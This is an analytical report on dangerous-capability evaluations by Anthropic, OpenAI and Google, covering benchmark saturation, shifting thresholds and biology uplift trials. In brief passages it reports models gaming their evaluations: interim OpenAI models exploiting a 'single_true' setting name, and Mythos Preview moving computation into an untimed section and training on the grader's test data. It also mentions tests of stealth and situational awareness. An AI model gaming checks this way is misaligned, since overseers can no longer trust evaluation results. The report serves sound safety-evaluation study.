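One of the public tests was ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In June, Epoch AI could still see a gap between leading models on it. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Another public test, SRE-Bench, requires a model to work out how 262 compiled programs function without seeing their source code. OpenAI was using it in a system card for the first time, and GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2 percent of it within four tries, compared with 68.7 percent for its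 predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI doubts that the perfect ExploitBench score reflects skill alone. In one task, the model received the description of a 2023 flaw and failed to exploit it, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to take control. Its training data evidently included some of the history the benchmark draws on. OpenAI therefore built a second version using only flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ends. GPT-6 Astra still did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

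Some of the new tests still had plenty of room for higher scores. Sandbox Bench is an internal set of 22 challenges built on software like that used in OpenAI's own systems, and all but one of its flaws were previously unknown. GPT-6 Astra solved 10 of the 22 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1. Sandbox Bench could therefore show a large jump between models, which ExploitBench could no longer do.

Another of the six, SEC-bench Pro, had a false ceiling. It asks models to find flaws in JavaScript engines, and its public grading program could not reliably tell whether a model had found the intended one. OpenAI concluded that these errors capped scores and added a second AI agent to check each solution. Comparing scores across the two grading methods would therefore overstate progress.

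GPT-6 Astra's cyber entry is mixed for these reasons, but OpenAI still reached a conclusion. Its experts gathered rule-in evidence by letting the model attack a real browser and a real operating system without guidance, and it broke into both.

### Biology: past the bar, with room above it

Scores on biology tests mostly fall well short of the maximum. The clearest example is a set of 322 virology questions written for the nonprofit SecureBio and used by more than one developer. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by several statements. An answer is correct only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Experts averaged 22.1 percent.

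Anthropic took that average as its bar, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 percent. OpenAI used the score of roughly the top fifth of experts, 31 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 percent. Both models are far above either bar but could still score much higher. The test can no longer support a claim that a model knows less than a virologist, but it can still rank models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had scored lower, at 39.7 percent.

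#### Anthropic's two thresholds

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had met or passed Anthropic's bars for its lower biology threshold on every test except one, which asks a model to design DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and get past the screening that gene-synthesis companies run on orders. No model reliably designed fragments that did both.

On two long virology exercises, scores had bunched near the top and no longer followed the order of Anthropic's model releases. For the influenza exercise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.845 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, although Opus 4.6, the newest model, was the strongest on nearly every other biology measure. Each figure is the best of five runs, so we can't tell from the scores whether the reversal is noise or Opus 4.6 is slightly worse at this exercise.

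The threshold at issue, though, was the higher one, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic judged its automated tests for that threshold to be largely saturated too, and three results support this:

- Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model to pass the lower bar on all six tasks in a set of computational biology exercises. Earlier models had failed at least one.
- It beat the human experts on a second computational biology test, which covers ordinary, beneficial research.
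- It scored 60.3 percent on questions about unusual biological engineering, and people with biology PhDs scored 14 percent on a subset of them.

Anthropic did not treat the last test as strong evidence in either direction. Scores had risen a little with each model, and the company worried that a series of small steps could hide the moment when a model crosses an important line. The same worry applies to any test whose scores have passed its threshold and are still rising.

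The entry for Claude Opus 4.5 is mixed because some tests had saturated but the model had not passed all six computational tasks. Anthropic dropped the saturated tests from its next assessment. In November 2025 the company said rule-outs were becoming "increasingly difficult", partly because the model was approaching or passing high levels on the tests and partly because the company knew too little about state weapons programmes to say which abilities mattered.

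#### A crossed line that Google redrew

In biology, Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro looks better than its assessment of the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, although Gemini 3 Pro is more capable. Deep Think reached the alert threshold in 2025. Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the capability threshold, but later concluded that it had not.

Google then updated its framework in September 2025 to assess how much extra harm a model would cause in the world, rather than mainly its abilities in isolation. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under the new method, although it did significantly better on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, with a notable gain on the part about planning DNA cloning. Its performance on SecureBio's virology questions did not change significantly.

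The redrawn line may well be better. Google considers multiple-choice scores a high-level signal, because the knowledge they test is necessary but far from sufficient for causing harm. But the table's "informative" label depends on the change of method as much as on the model.

#### OpenAI's replacements

OpenAI runs separate sets of biology tests for its two levels. The table gives its threshold for each test and GPT-6 Astra's score. For the High tests, the figure in brackets counts every refusal as correct. OpenAI does this because the model declines some dangerous questions that it could probably answer.

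| Test | Level | Bar | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | High | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| Fixing errors in published protocols (108) | High | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge (60) | High | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols (156) | High | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will package | Critical | 0.60 | 0.528 |
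| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which bat coronaviruses enter which cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a bacterial virus and its host evolve | Critical | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

OpenAI counts three of the four High tests as past their bars, but the result on one of them, the tacit-knowledge test, depends on how OpenAI scores refusals. The scores correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions, which puts the model past the bar if every refusal counts as correct and well below it if none does. Counting them as correct is cautious and probably close to the truth, since the model answered 38 of the other 44 questions correctly. But because about a quarter of the answers were refusals, the score reflects safety training as well as knowledge of biology.

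OpenAI considers two of these tests, the tacit-knowledge set and the set of unpublished protocols, possibly saturated and may retire them. On the unpublished protocols, the model got only about half the questions right, or 63 percent with refusals included. As with CyberGym, the developer applies the word "saturated" to a test that appears to have a lot of headroom. The highest achievable score may be much lower than 100 percent because some questions are ambiguous, or OpenAI may mean only that the test gives no more information about the High level. It isn't clear from the system card which is right.

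GPT-6 Astra failed all four tests for the Critical level, and OpenAI concluded that the model does not need Critical safeguards in biology. This is the original form of the inability argument, in which failed component tests support the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. It works because the tests are easier than the full task. In the protein test, for example, the model is given laboratory measurements for about half the mutations and has to predict the rest. That is a much narrower job than designing something new, so a model that does it poorly is unlikely to manage the design work.

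This argument depends heavily on where the bars are set, and three of them are new. OpenAI says setting them is difficult, calls them preliminary and expects to change them. It chose them through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If the bar for the coronavirus test were 0.40 instead of 0.75, GPT-6 Astra would exceed it. A new test with an untested bar gives a developer informative results for a while, but the developer can't yet be sure what those results rule out.

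OpenAI was retiring two tests in the same assessment for reasons unrelated to any ceiling. In one, the model had to pick the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. The bar was 30 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored zero. OpenAI found that some interim versions had learned that only one answer was right from a setting whose name contained "single_true". In the other, the model had to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, and the sequences were graded by another AI model's predictions. The bar was a 90 percent win rate against a free design tool, and GPT-6 Astra won 11 percent of the time. OpenAI worried that stronger models would learn to copy the grader's mistakes.

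Those scores were also lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A test on which the best model scores zero has a floor effect, the opposite of a ceiling effect, since it can't separate weak models from very weak ones. A developer can still record a failure, but it is weak evidence unless someone can show that a dangerous model would have passed.

### AI research

On one of Anthropic's suites of AI research tasks, where the rule-out bar was 0.6, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. On a second suite, which asks models to improve machine-learning code, Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than Claude Opus 4.5 on every task and passed the bar on most of them. Anthropic said in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had "just barely" reached the bars. The following February it called most of the automated tests saturated and planned to discontinue them. For both models, it relied mainly on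 asking its technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that take people several hours each. The model scored substantially below the alert threshold, and Google treated this as sufficient. Its reasoning, which holds only while scores stay low, is that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model that does badly even there is unlikely to speed up AI progress much.

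OpenAI had changed its tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. One old test was becoming saturated, and another turned out to contain problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions. In the main replacement, a model must find bugs in real OpenAI experiments. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of 41 problems, which was still below the bar for High. The inability claim that followed lasted only until November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days after the GPT-6 Astra card. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the new model High for AI self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, stayed below that level.

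### When each developer first reached this state

The four assessments give a rough order of events. Each developer had reached the state described in the table by the date shown, possibly with an earlier release.

| Developer | Biology | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Some tests by November 2025, most by February 2026 | February 2026 | November 2025 |
| Google | Alert threshold reached in 2025, then redrawn | Alert threshold reached in 2025, near the ceiling by November | Not reached by November 2025 |
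| OpenAI | One test in April 2025, most High tests by September 2026 | High tests by September 2026 | One test before GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI was early to use the term, describing one biology test as "reaching saturation" in the April 2025 system card for its o3 model. By September 2026 it had largely stopped using component tests to argue that its models were below High in biology, and was treating the models as High as a precaution. Google first raised an alarm in cyber, with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

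In the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic predicted that models would soon solve all the short, well-defined tasks that human experts can, and would be held back by much longer tasks and by working with people and organisations over time. If that is right, even new short tests will soon stop producing failures that developers can cite as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

The differences between developers partly reflect their testing habits. OpenAI, which replaced most of its tests, is the only one of the three with no entry past the bar or at the ceiling. Anthropic mostly kept its older tests, reported that they were no longer informative, and moved on to other evidence. The "informative" entries in OpenAI's rows therefore don't show that GPT-6 Astra is less capable than Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra came out seven months later and was tested on tasks that OpenAI had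 built or chosen to be difficult for it.

All three companies also score in ways that raise results. Google requires only one success in as many as 200 tries, OpenAI counts refusals as correct, and Anthropic reports the highest biology score of any version of the model, including versions without safety training. These rules make sense for avoiding underestimates, but they also let models pass the bars sooner than they would under ordinary scoring.

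### What the count leaves out

The table omits several major releases. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a full count should include each pair once. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate test sets for the High and Critical levels in biology.

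An outside assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found mixed changes compared with earlier models and no distinct step up in biological ability. Such a result is easiest to trust when the tests leave room for higher scores.

Google has fewer reports to count. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, which collects the company's full safety reports, listed only one, for Gemini 3 Pro.

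Whole kinds of danger are missing too. Anthropic runs no chemical tests of its own. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk, but Anthropic doesn't publish the results. OpenAI prioritises biology over chemistry and uses the biology results for both. The biology and chemistry column therefore effectively covers only biology. Google also tests for two abilities that a model would need to undermine human control. Those component tests were still informative, because Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges on awareness of its own situation and 1 of 4 on acting unnoticed.

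### Compared with ordinary benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues judged 29 of 60 general language benchmarks saturated, which gives a sense of how common saturation is outside safety testing. They also recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as how it was built and its question format, to see which went with a longer useful life. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, and those written by experts were saturated less often than others. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, and neither did translating questions out of English.

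The share that Akhtar and colleagues report isn't comparable to the five entries out of eleven here, because only the two ceiling entries resemble what they call saturation. Their definition doesn't include a danger level, so a test that is merely past its bar would not count as saturated.

The finding about private data fits OpenAI's biology results. The tacit-knowledge questions have never been published, yet OpenAI thinks models may have saturated them. The only High test that GPT-6 Astra still fails uses errors introduced into well-known published protocols. It asks for written answers to questions that were originally multiple-choice, which OpenAI expected to make it harder. That change seems to have done more to keep this test informative than secrecy did for the tacit-knowledge test, though with four tests and one model, this is a hint at most. Secrecy only stops a model from memorising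 the answers, so a model that can work them out will pass anyway.

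## What biology trials of the whole task can carry on their own

Anthropic based its biology claims for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on trials with people, because the question sets could no longer rule much out. The trials that followed in 2026 were small and changed from one release to the next.

### How an uplift trial runs

The organisers recruit people with similar training. The control group works without the model but can use the internet. Everyone gets the same task and working time, and graders mark the results against a fixed scheme.

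In Anthropic's trial on reconstructing a difficult virus, the biologists had no background in weapons or biodefence and 16 hours to write their protocols. Other scientists had already described the virus in print. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, which awards up to 96 points and checks for the 18 critical failures.

To keep refusals from being mistaken for inability, the model group uses a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes the released model refuse dangerous requests.

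The bar applies only to the average number of critical failures in the model group, and a lower average is more worrying. Comparison with the control group shows how much of the result comes from the model, since a group of unusually good biologists would make few mistakes with any assistant.

### The protocol trial across four models

Anthropic has reported this trial for four models:

| Who wrote the protocols | Group size | Days allowed | Mean critical failures out of 18 |
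|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4 | – | 2 | 8.4 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than the model it replaced on both critical failures and the rubric score (0.52 against 0.61). In the first three rows, failures fell as the number of days rose, from 8.4 with two days to 6.6 with three and 5.6 with four. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the differences. The number of days may matter even when the working hours are the same, because people who sleep on a plan can notice problems in it.

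The Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview groups can be compared most reliably because only they had the same number of days. Anthropic reported that the Mythos Preview protocols were better on average than the Opus 4.6 ones, and significantly better than those of a six-person control group. The best protocol in each of these two model groups had two critical failures, so the typical participant did better with Mythos Preview but the strongest did not.

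The five runs without a person checked elicitation. If the biologists had been using the model badly, it might have done much better alone with more tools. Instead, the model did about as well as they did, with three to five critical failures per protocol, and its protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the human group's. So the biologists' poor use of the model probably wasn't hiding a large ability, at least not one that Anthropic's own tools could bring out.

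### The bar that moved

Anthropic had said in earlier rounds that an average below 4.5 critical failures, a quarter of the 18, would be an important sign of growing capability. In February 2026, it lowered this threshold to 1.8, a tenth of the 18, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it made the change because of further analysis and expert advice, and that the new figure better represented the bottlenecks people meet when turning a complex protocol into physical work.

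Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 and met neither the old bar nor the new one, so the change did not affect that release. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old bar but was far from meeting the new one.

The new number has a decent argument behind it. Suppose a critical failure is equally likely on each of the 18 checks, and failures are independent. A group averaging 4.5 failures then has a 25 percent chance of failing each check, so it would produce a protocol with no critical failures about 0.6 percent of the time (0.75^18). A group averaging 1.8 would do so about 15 percent of the time. By this rough estimate, the old bar would have flagged a model whose users got everything right once in about 180 attempts.

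But an early warning should come before the danger does. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommended setting bars well below the point of real danger, and the new bar removes most of that margin. The best individual protocols from Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview users had two critical failures each, so even a group in which everyone matched them would miss a bar of 1.8.

The independence assumption may also be badly wrong. If most participants have trouble with the same four or five steps, a later model that has learned those steps could take a whole group from 4.3 to nearly zero in one release. A threshold of 4.5 would give some warning of that, but one of 1.8 might give none.

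It is uncertain whether Mythos Preview met the old bar. Its best protocol had two critical failures, and ten of the twelve had at least four. With an average of 4.3, this implies a standard deviation of about 1 or more, so the 95 percent interval can't be much narrower than 3.7 to 4.9. Twelve people are too few to tell whether the true average is above or below 4.5, but enough to tell that it is above 1.8.

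The trial's role changed as well. In February, Anthropic used it as evidence about its higher biology threshold, which then concerned help to state programmes. By April, Anthropic had redefined that threshold around new weapons that could cause far worse catastrophes than past ones, and it listed the protocol trial under known weapons, which its lower threshold covered. It therefore needed other evidence to claim that Mythos Preview was below the higher threshold. It was already applying the lower threshold's safeguards to the model.

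### Trials of new ideas, and expert ratings

In the creative-biology trial of February 2026, twenty PhD biologists had to do novel work instead of following a known procedure. The threshold Anthropic registered in advance was a significant difference between the groups and full success by at least some participants.

The model group scored about twice as high as the control group. But the graders did not broadly judge any one plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed, and people using Opus 4.6 did not do significantly better than people using Opus 4.5. Doubling a score also means little without knowing the control group's score, because a plan that scores twice as high as a poor one can still be poor.

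For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a trial closer to the real threat. Ten PhD-level biologists each had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological event, and several outside experts graded the plans independently. A single plan would have met the bar if the graders thought that the model had helped substantially and that someone could credibly carry out the plan, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models.

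No plan met the bar. Specialists found technical gaps in even the best, and the graders noticed that the model sometimes built on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. All ten participants had the model, so the trial compared it with earlier models, not with people working unaided.

Anthropic also runs expert red teaming, in which specialists try to develop a harmful scenario with the model's help. They then rate how much it helped, from 0 for nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches to 4 for rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could provide. A 2 means the model saved an expert meaningful time, and a 3 means it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. They also rate the plan's feasibility from 0 to 3.

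For the higher threshold, the worrying result would be a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from at least three of them. More than a dozen experts rated Mythos Preview, with a median of 2. Two of the biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

The absence of any 4s is informative even with only twelve experts. If a third of all suitable experts would have given a 4, the chance that none of the twelve did would be about 0.8 percent. But some of the ratings may be too high. Several experts found that the model helped most with the subjects they knew least about, and one of them warned that this might be because people miss errors outside their own field.

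The specialists did better than the trial participants in one respect, consistently reaching largely feasible scenarios with the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview multiplies people's existing abilities. This is reassuring about beginners, but not about a well-funded team that includes a specialist.

### What no successes among twelve people can rule out

None of the twelve people using Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol, but twelve attempts are too few to show that people with this training can't produce one with this model.

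If the true chance of success is p, the chance that all of n independent attempts fail is (1 − p) to the power of n. The usual one-sided 95 percent bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 12 this gives 22 percent. If more than 22 percent of such biologists could write a complete protocol with the model, twelve failures in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Any lower rate is compatible with the result. The table shows how slowly the bound falls as the group grows.

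| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

To put an upper bound of 5 percent on the success rate, Anthropic would need 59 participants in the model group, and all of them would have to fail. At 16 hours each, that is over 900 hours of work by PhD biologists before grading. The count would have to restart with every major release, because participants in earlier trials used weaker models and their failures are weak evidence about the new one.

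A trial of this size can also easily miss a real ability. If one user in ten could succeed, twelve people would all fail 28 percent of the time. The scenario trial had ten participants and needed only one success to reach its bar, so at the same success rate it would miss the ability about 35 percent of the time.

The critical-failure counts are more informative than a record of success or failure alone, because a group averaging 4.3 failures is further from success than one averaging 1. Under the rough model used above for the two bars, a group averaging 4.3 would complete the protocol without a critical failure about 0.7 percent of the time, so the true success rate is probably far below 22 percent. That estimate assumes that mistakes are independent, while the 22 percent bound assumes only that the participants work separately and resemble the people of interest.

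The bound applies only to the people who took part in the trial, and they may not closely resemble the people the thresholds cover. The lower threshold covers people with basic technical training, who would presumably do worse than PhD biologists. The higher one, as Anthropic defined it in April, covers teams with expert backing and moderate resources, which could do better than one biologist with two days' worth of hours.

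### Smaller and more varied trials after April 2026

Anthropic last reported the protocol trial for Mythos Preview. It did not list the trial among its evaluations for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, so the series ended while the counts were falling. The scenario trial continued in a new form. Five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models, wrote plans with the model. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one.

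Teams of three resemble a real group more closely than a lone biologist does, but using them cuts the sample from ten attempts to five. Zero successes in five attempts would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 45 percent.

A parallel chemistry trial compared seven PhD chemists who used the model with three who did not. The model group did significantly better. Its plans looked plausible on paper, but untested physical assumptions and problems of scale would have limited them. The specialists who probed the model's chemistry rated its help at or near the level of a knowledgeable specialist.

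The result that worried Anthropic most came from a harmless task, designing a way to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Six PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to do it. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the strategies, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

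By then, Anthropic had restated its higher threshold as the ability to substitute for the scarce experts a weapons project would otherwise have to recruit. The exercise tests almost exactly this, and more strictly than necessary, because the specialists had the model too. A generalist who keeps up with them can presumably also keep up with a specialist working without it.

Still, there were only six teams, three of generalists and three of specialists. If background made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so the ranking is no evidence that they do better. The specialists' lack of a clear advantage is more useful to know, but with so few teams, a moderate advantage could easily have gone unseen.

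The order of specialists and generalists can easily change. When Anthropic repeated the crop exercise in September for Claude Mythos 5.1, with two specialist and three generalist teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead. The graders still couldn't reliably tell which reports came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

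Anthropic reported no uplift trial with a control group for that model. It says it may skip such trials for models that do not push the frontier, since the results are unlikely to change its assessment. That left red teaming, in which the biologists' median rating was again 2. Two of the three chemists gave a 3 and the third gave a 0, but three ratings are too few to tell which is the outlier.

Anthropic cautioned that the helpful-only version the red teamers used may have had worse judgment than the released model, which would make the released model look weaker than it is. The company said this modestly reduced its confidence.

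*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results for Claude Mythos 5.2 from two new exercises of the same kind, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth elements. No report from any model so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures can't be compared with the 40 to 95 days from June because the tasks differ.

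Of the sixteen participants in each exercise, thirteen in one and fourteen in the other said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the higher threshold but asked what score would have put it above it. His complaint also fairly applies to the crop exercise. Anthropic had numerical bars for the protocol trial and the expert ratings, but it called the June result its strongest single signal and then used judgment to weigh it against the model's weaknesses.

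Those weaknesses have been fairly stable. Reviewers of both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 found that the models offered few new ideas and that their early plans were too optimistic. Anthropic relied on several of the same weaknesses when it kept Claude Opus 5.5 below the higher threshold in September. In June it had said that the decision was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 might already substitute for world-class experts in a few areas. From then on, Anthropic claimed that the model was strong in many parts of the work but lacked the judgment to put them together, which only trials of people attempting the whole task can show.

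### Novices in a real laboratory

These trials all end with a document. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of laboratory work, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with language models or with the internet alone. They attempted a set of practical tasks that together stand in for building a virus, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

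In the model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the workflow, against 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group, a difference well within chance. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. The clearest was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded against 55 percent. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that the model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

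This trial is much better evidence than a dozen written protocols because it measured a physical outcome and its control group was as large as the model group. It shows that mid-2025 models did not make novices competent virologists over one summer.

The trial does not show that the models had no effect. With four completions in one group and five in the other, the ratio of their completion rates could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly three. A trial would need roughly 320 people per group, four times as many as took part, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 percent rate. The test was so hard that almost everyone failed, so it could easily miss moderate help.

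The models are also old by now. The trial ended before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and the average number of critical failures in written protocols has since fallen from 5.6 to 4.3. The result doesn't establish a limit on what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. Because the participants were novices, the trial also provides no evidence about the higher threshold, which is about teams that include experts.

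### From a written protocol to a finished one

Developers often cite the gap between a good protocol and a working result as a reason for comfort. Anthropic stresses that even a protocol with a perfect score would leave a great deal to do, because the procedure is difficult even for experts. Someone following it needs steady technique, good materials and the ability to tell when a step has gone wrong. The laboratory trial supports this, since models that already scored well on biology benchmarks gave novices little measurable help in the lab.

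For this reason, meeting the bar of 1.8 would not show that a model is dangerous. But no model has met it so far, and Anthropic's argument relies on these failures. It assumes that a plan that fails on paper would also fail in practice, so the gap between paper and practice weakens the argument.

A project can recover from a critical failure that ruins the written protocol. Participants in the trial wrote for 16 hours without running any steps. People in a laboratory can see that a step failed, ask the model why, and try again, possibly for months. The virology troubleshooting questions test this kind of diagnosis, and the leading models score far above the average expert on them.

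How much a chance to retry matters depends on how well a person and a model recover from mistakes together. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic saw that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while users who didn't carried them forward. A novice would therefore gain less from retrying than an expert would, so the written trials probably understate the danger most for skilled teams.

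Experts disagree about how much of a barrier hands-on skill is. Most of those Anthropic surveyed thought tacit knowledge, the kind people learn by doing, is important, but some thought others overstate it as an obstacle. Anthropic says it isn't sure how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates come from a probabilistic model. It has funded longer studies of laboratory skill. Until someone repeats the bench trial with current models and several hundred people, any estimate of the gap will depend heavily on opinion.

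## AI research automation, where no whole-task test exists

In biology, a written protocol can stand in for the real project. Nobody has built an equivalent for the job of an AI researcher, which goes on for months, depends on colleagues and shared computers, and includes deciding what is worth working on. But the job is legal and ordinary, so developers can observe their own staff doing it every day with the newest model. Anthropic's claims about AI research have come to depend mostly on these observations.

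Anthropic asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher who works remotely. It then rewrote its policy to set a higher threshold, which it first applied in April 2026, to Claude Mythos Preview. A model can cross this threshold either by being able to substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or by dramatically speeding up AI progress, for instance by fitting two years of progress into one. Evidence that a model can't replace researchers doesn't rule out such a speedup, because the model might still clear a bottleneck that holds up everyone else.

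### The task suites

Anthropic's main suite has six machine-learning engineering tasks, which a model works on alone. Anthropic estimated how long an expert would need to reach a given score. In the kernel task, for example, the model rewrites a small, heavily used program to make it run faster. A 4-fold speedup represents about an hour of expert work, a 200-fold speedup about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. A second suite contains scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic's researchers have done. Anthropic's reasoning is that a model that can't do most of them could not be an entry-level researcher.

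The table shows the tasks that Anthropic kept reporting.

| Task | Mark | Expert time | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel speedup, standard scaffold | 300× | 40 hours | 190× | 399× | 431× | 449× |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | below 5.3 | 40 hours | 5.8 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 5.68 |
| Faster training of a small language model | 4× | 4–8 hours | 31× | 61× | 70× | 69× |
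| Training a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 4 hours | 21.0 | 30.9 | 29.5 | 31.3 |
| Compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% | 40 hours | 66% | 77% | 85% | 81% |
| Second suite, research projects | 0.60 | – | 0.61 | 0.65 | – | – |

The kernel scores show how much a result can depend on elicitation. A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached a best speedup of 190, lower than its predecessor's 252 and short of the 8-hour mark. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427 and passed the 40-hour mark. Concluding from the first result that Opus 4.6 couldn't do a day's work of this kind would have been wrong. Two months later, Mythos Preview reached 399 with the standard scaffold. Anthropic suspected that its tools were limiting abilities Opus 4.6 already had, and called its case for ruling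 out the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model.

No Claude model has passed the compiler task. If the threshold required the skill this task tests, that one failure would support an inability claim, by the reasoning in the template from Goemans and colleagues. Anthropic didn't use the failure that way, and I think most readers would agree that it shouldn't have.

Plenty of good AI researchers couldn't write such a compiler in a week, so a model could do their job without being able to either. Anthropic also rates Opus 5 and Mythos 5 about level in AI research, yet Opus 5 did worse on the compiler and missed the forecasting mark that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 had both beaten.

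Opus 4.6 also fell just short on an easier test, a set of 45 real software bugs that each take an engineer more than an hour to fix. The threshold was half of them, or 22.5, and the model averaged 21.24, about the same as Opus 4.5. The miss had no practical effect because the test belonged to a lower checkpoint, whose safeguards Anthropic already had in place. But it is odd for a model to pass most of the hard tasks and fall short on an easier test. Scoring may be part of the reason, since Anthropic averaged the bug-fixing score over 10 tries but reported the best of about 30 for most of the other tasks. Both models may also have hit a false ceiling because some bugs could not be fixed in a way the grader would accept.

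Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat. In the training task it moved the computation to an untimed part of the program, and in the forecasting task it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic threw out those runs and had people check every top score. In June Anthropic discovered that earlier runs of the training task had used whatever processor was available. Rerunning the task on one fixed processor type raised the published figures for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 by more than 40 percent. The table uses the corrected figures.

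By September Anthropic had stopped running the suite.

### Asking the staff

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked sixteen of its technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher in their field, given three months of work on scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Some of the last five had given other answers that conflicted with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. When the company contacted all five, each had either been thinking of an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. In the final count, none of the sixteen thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher under those conditions.

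The follow-up was reasonable, but it could only lower the count. Anthropic reported no second conversation with the eleven who had said no, and some of them might also have misread the question. The company also hadn't specified in advance how many positive answers would indicate that a model had passed the threshold. It said only that it would expect many, across most or all of its research areas.

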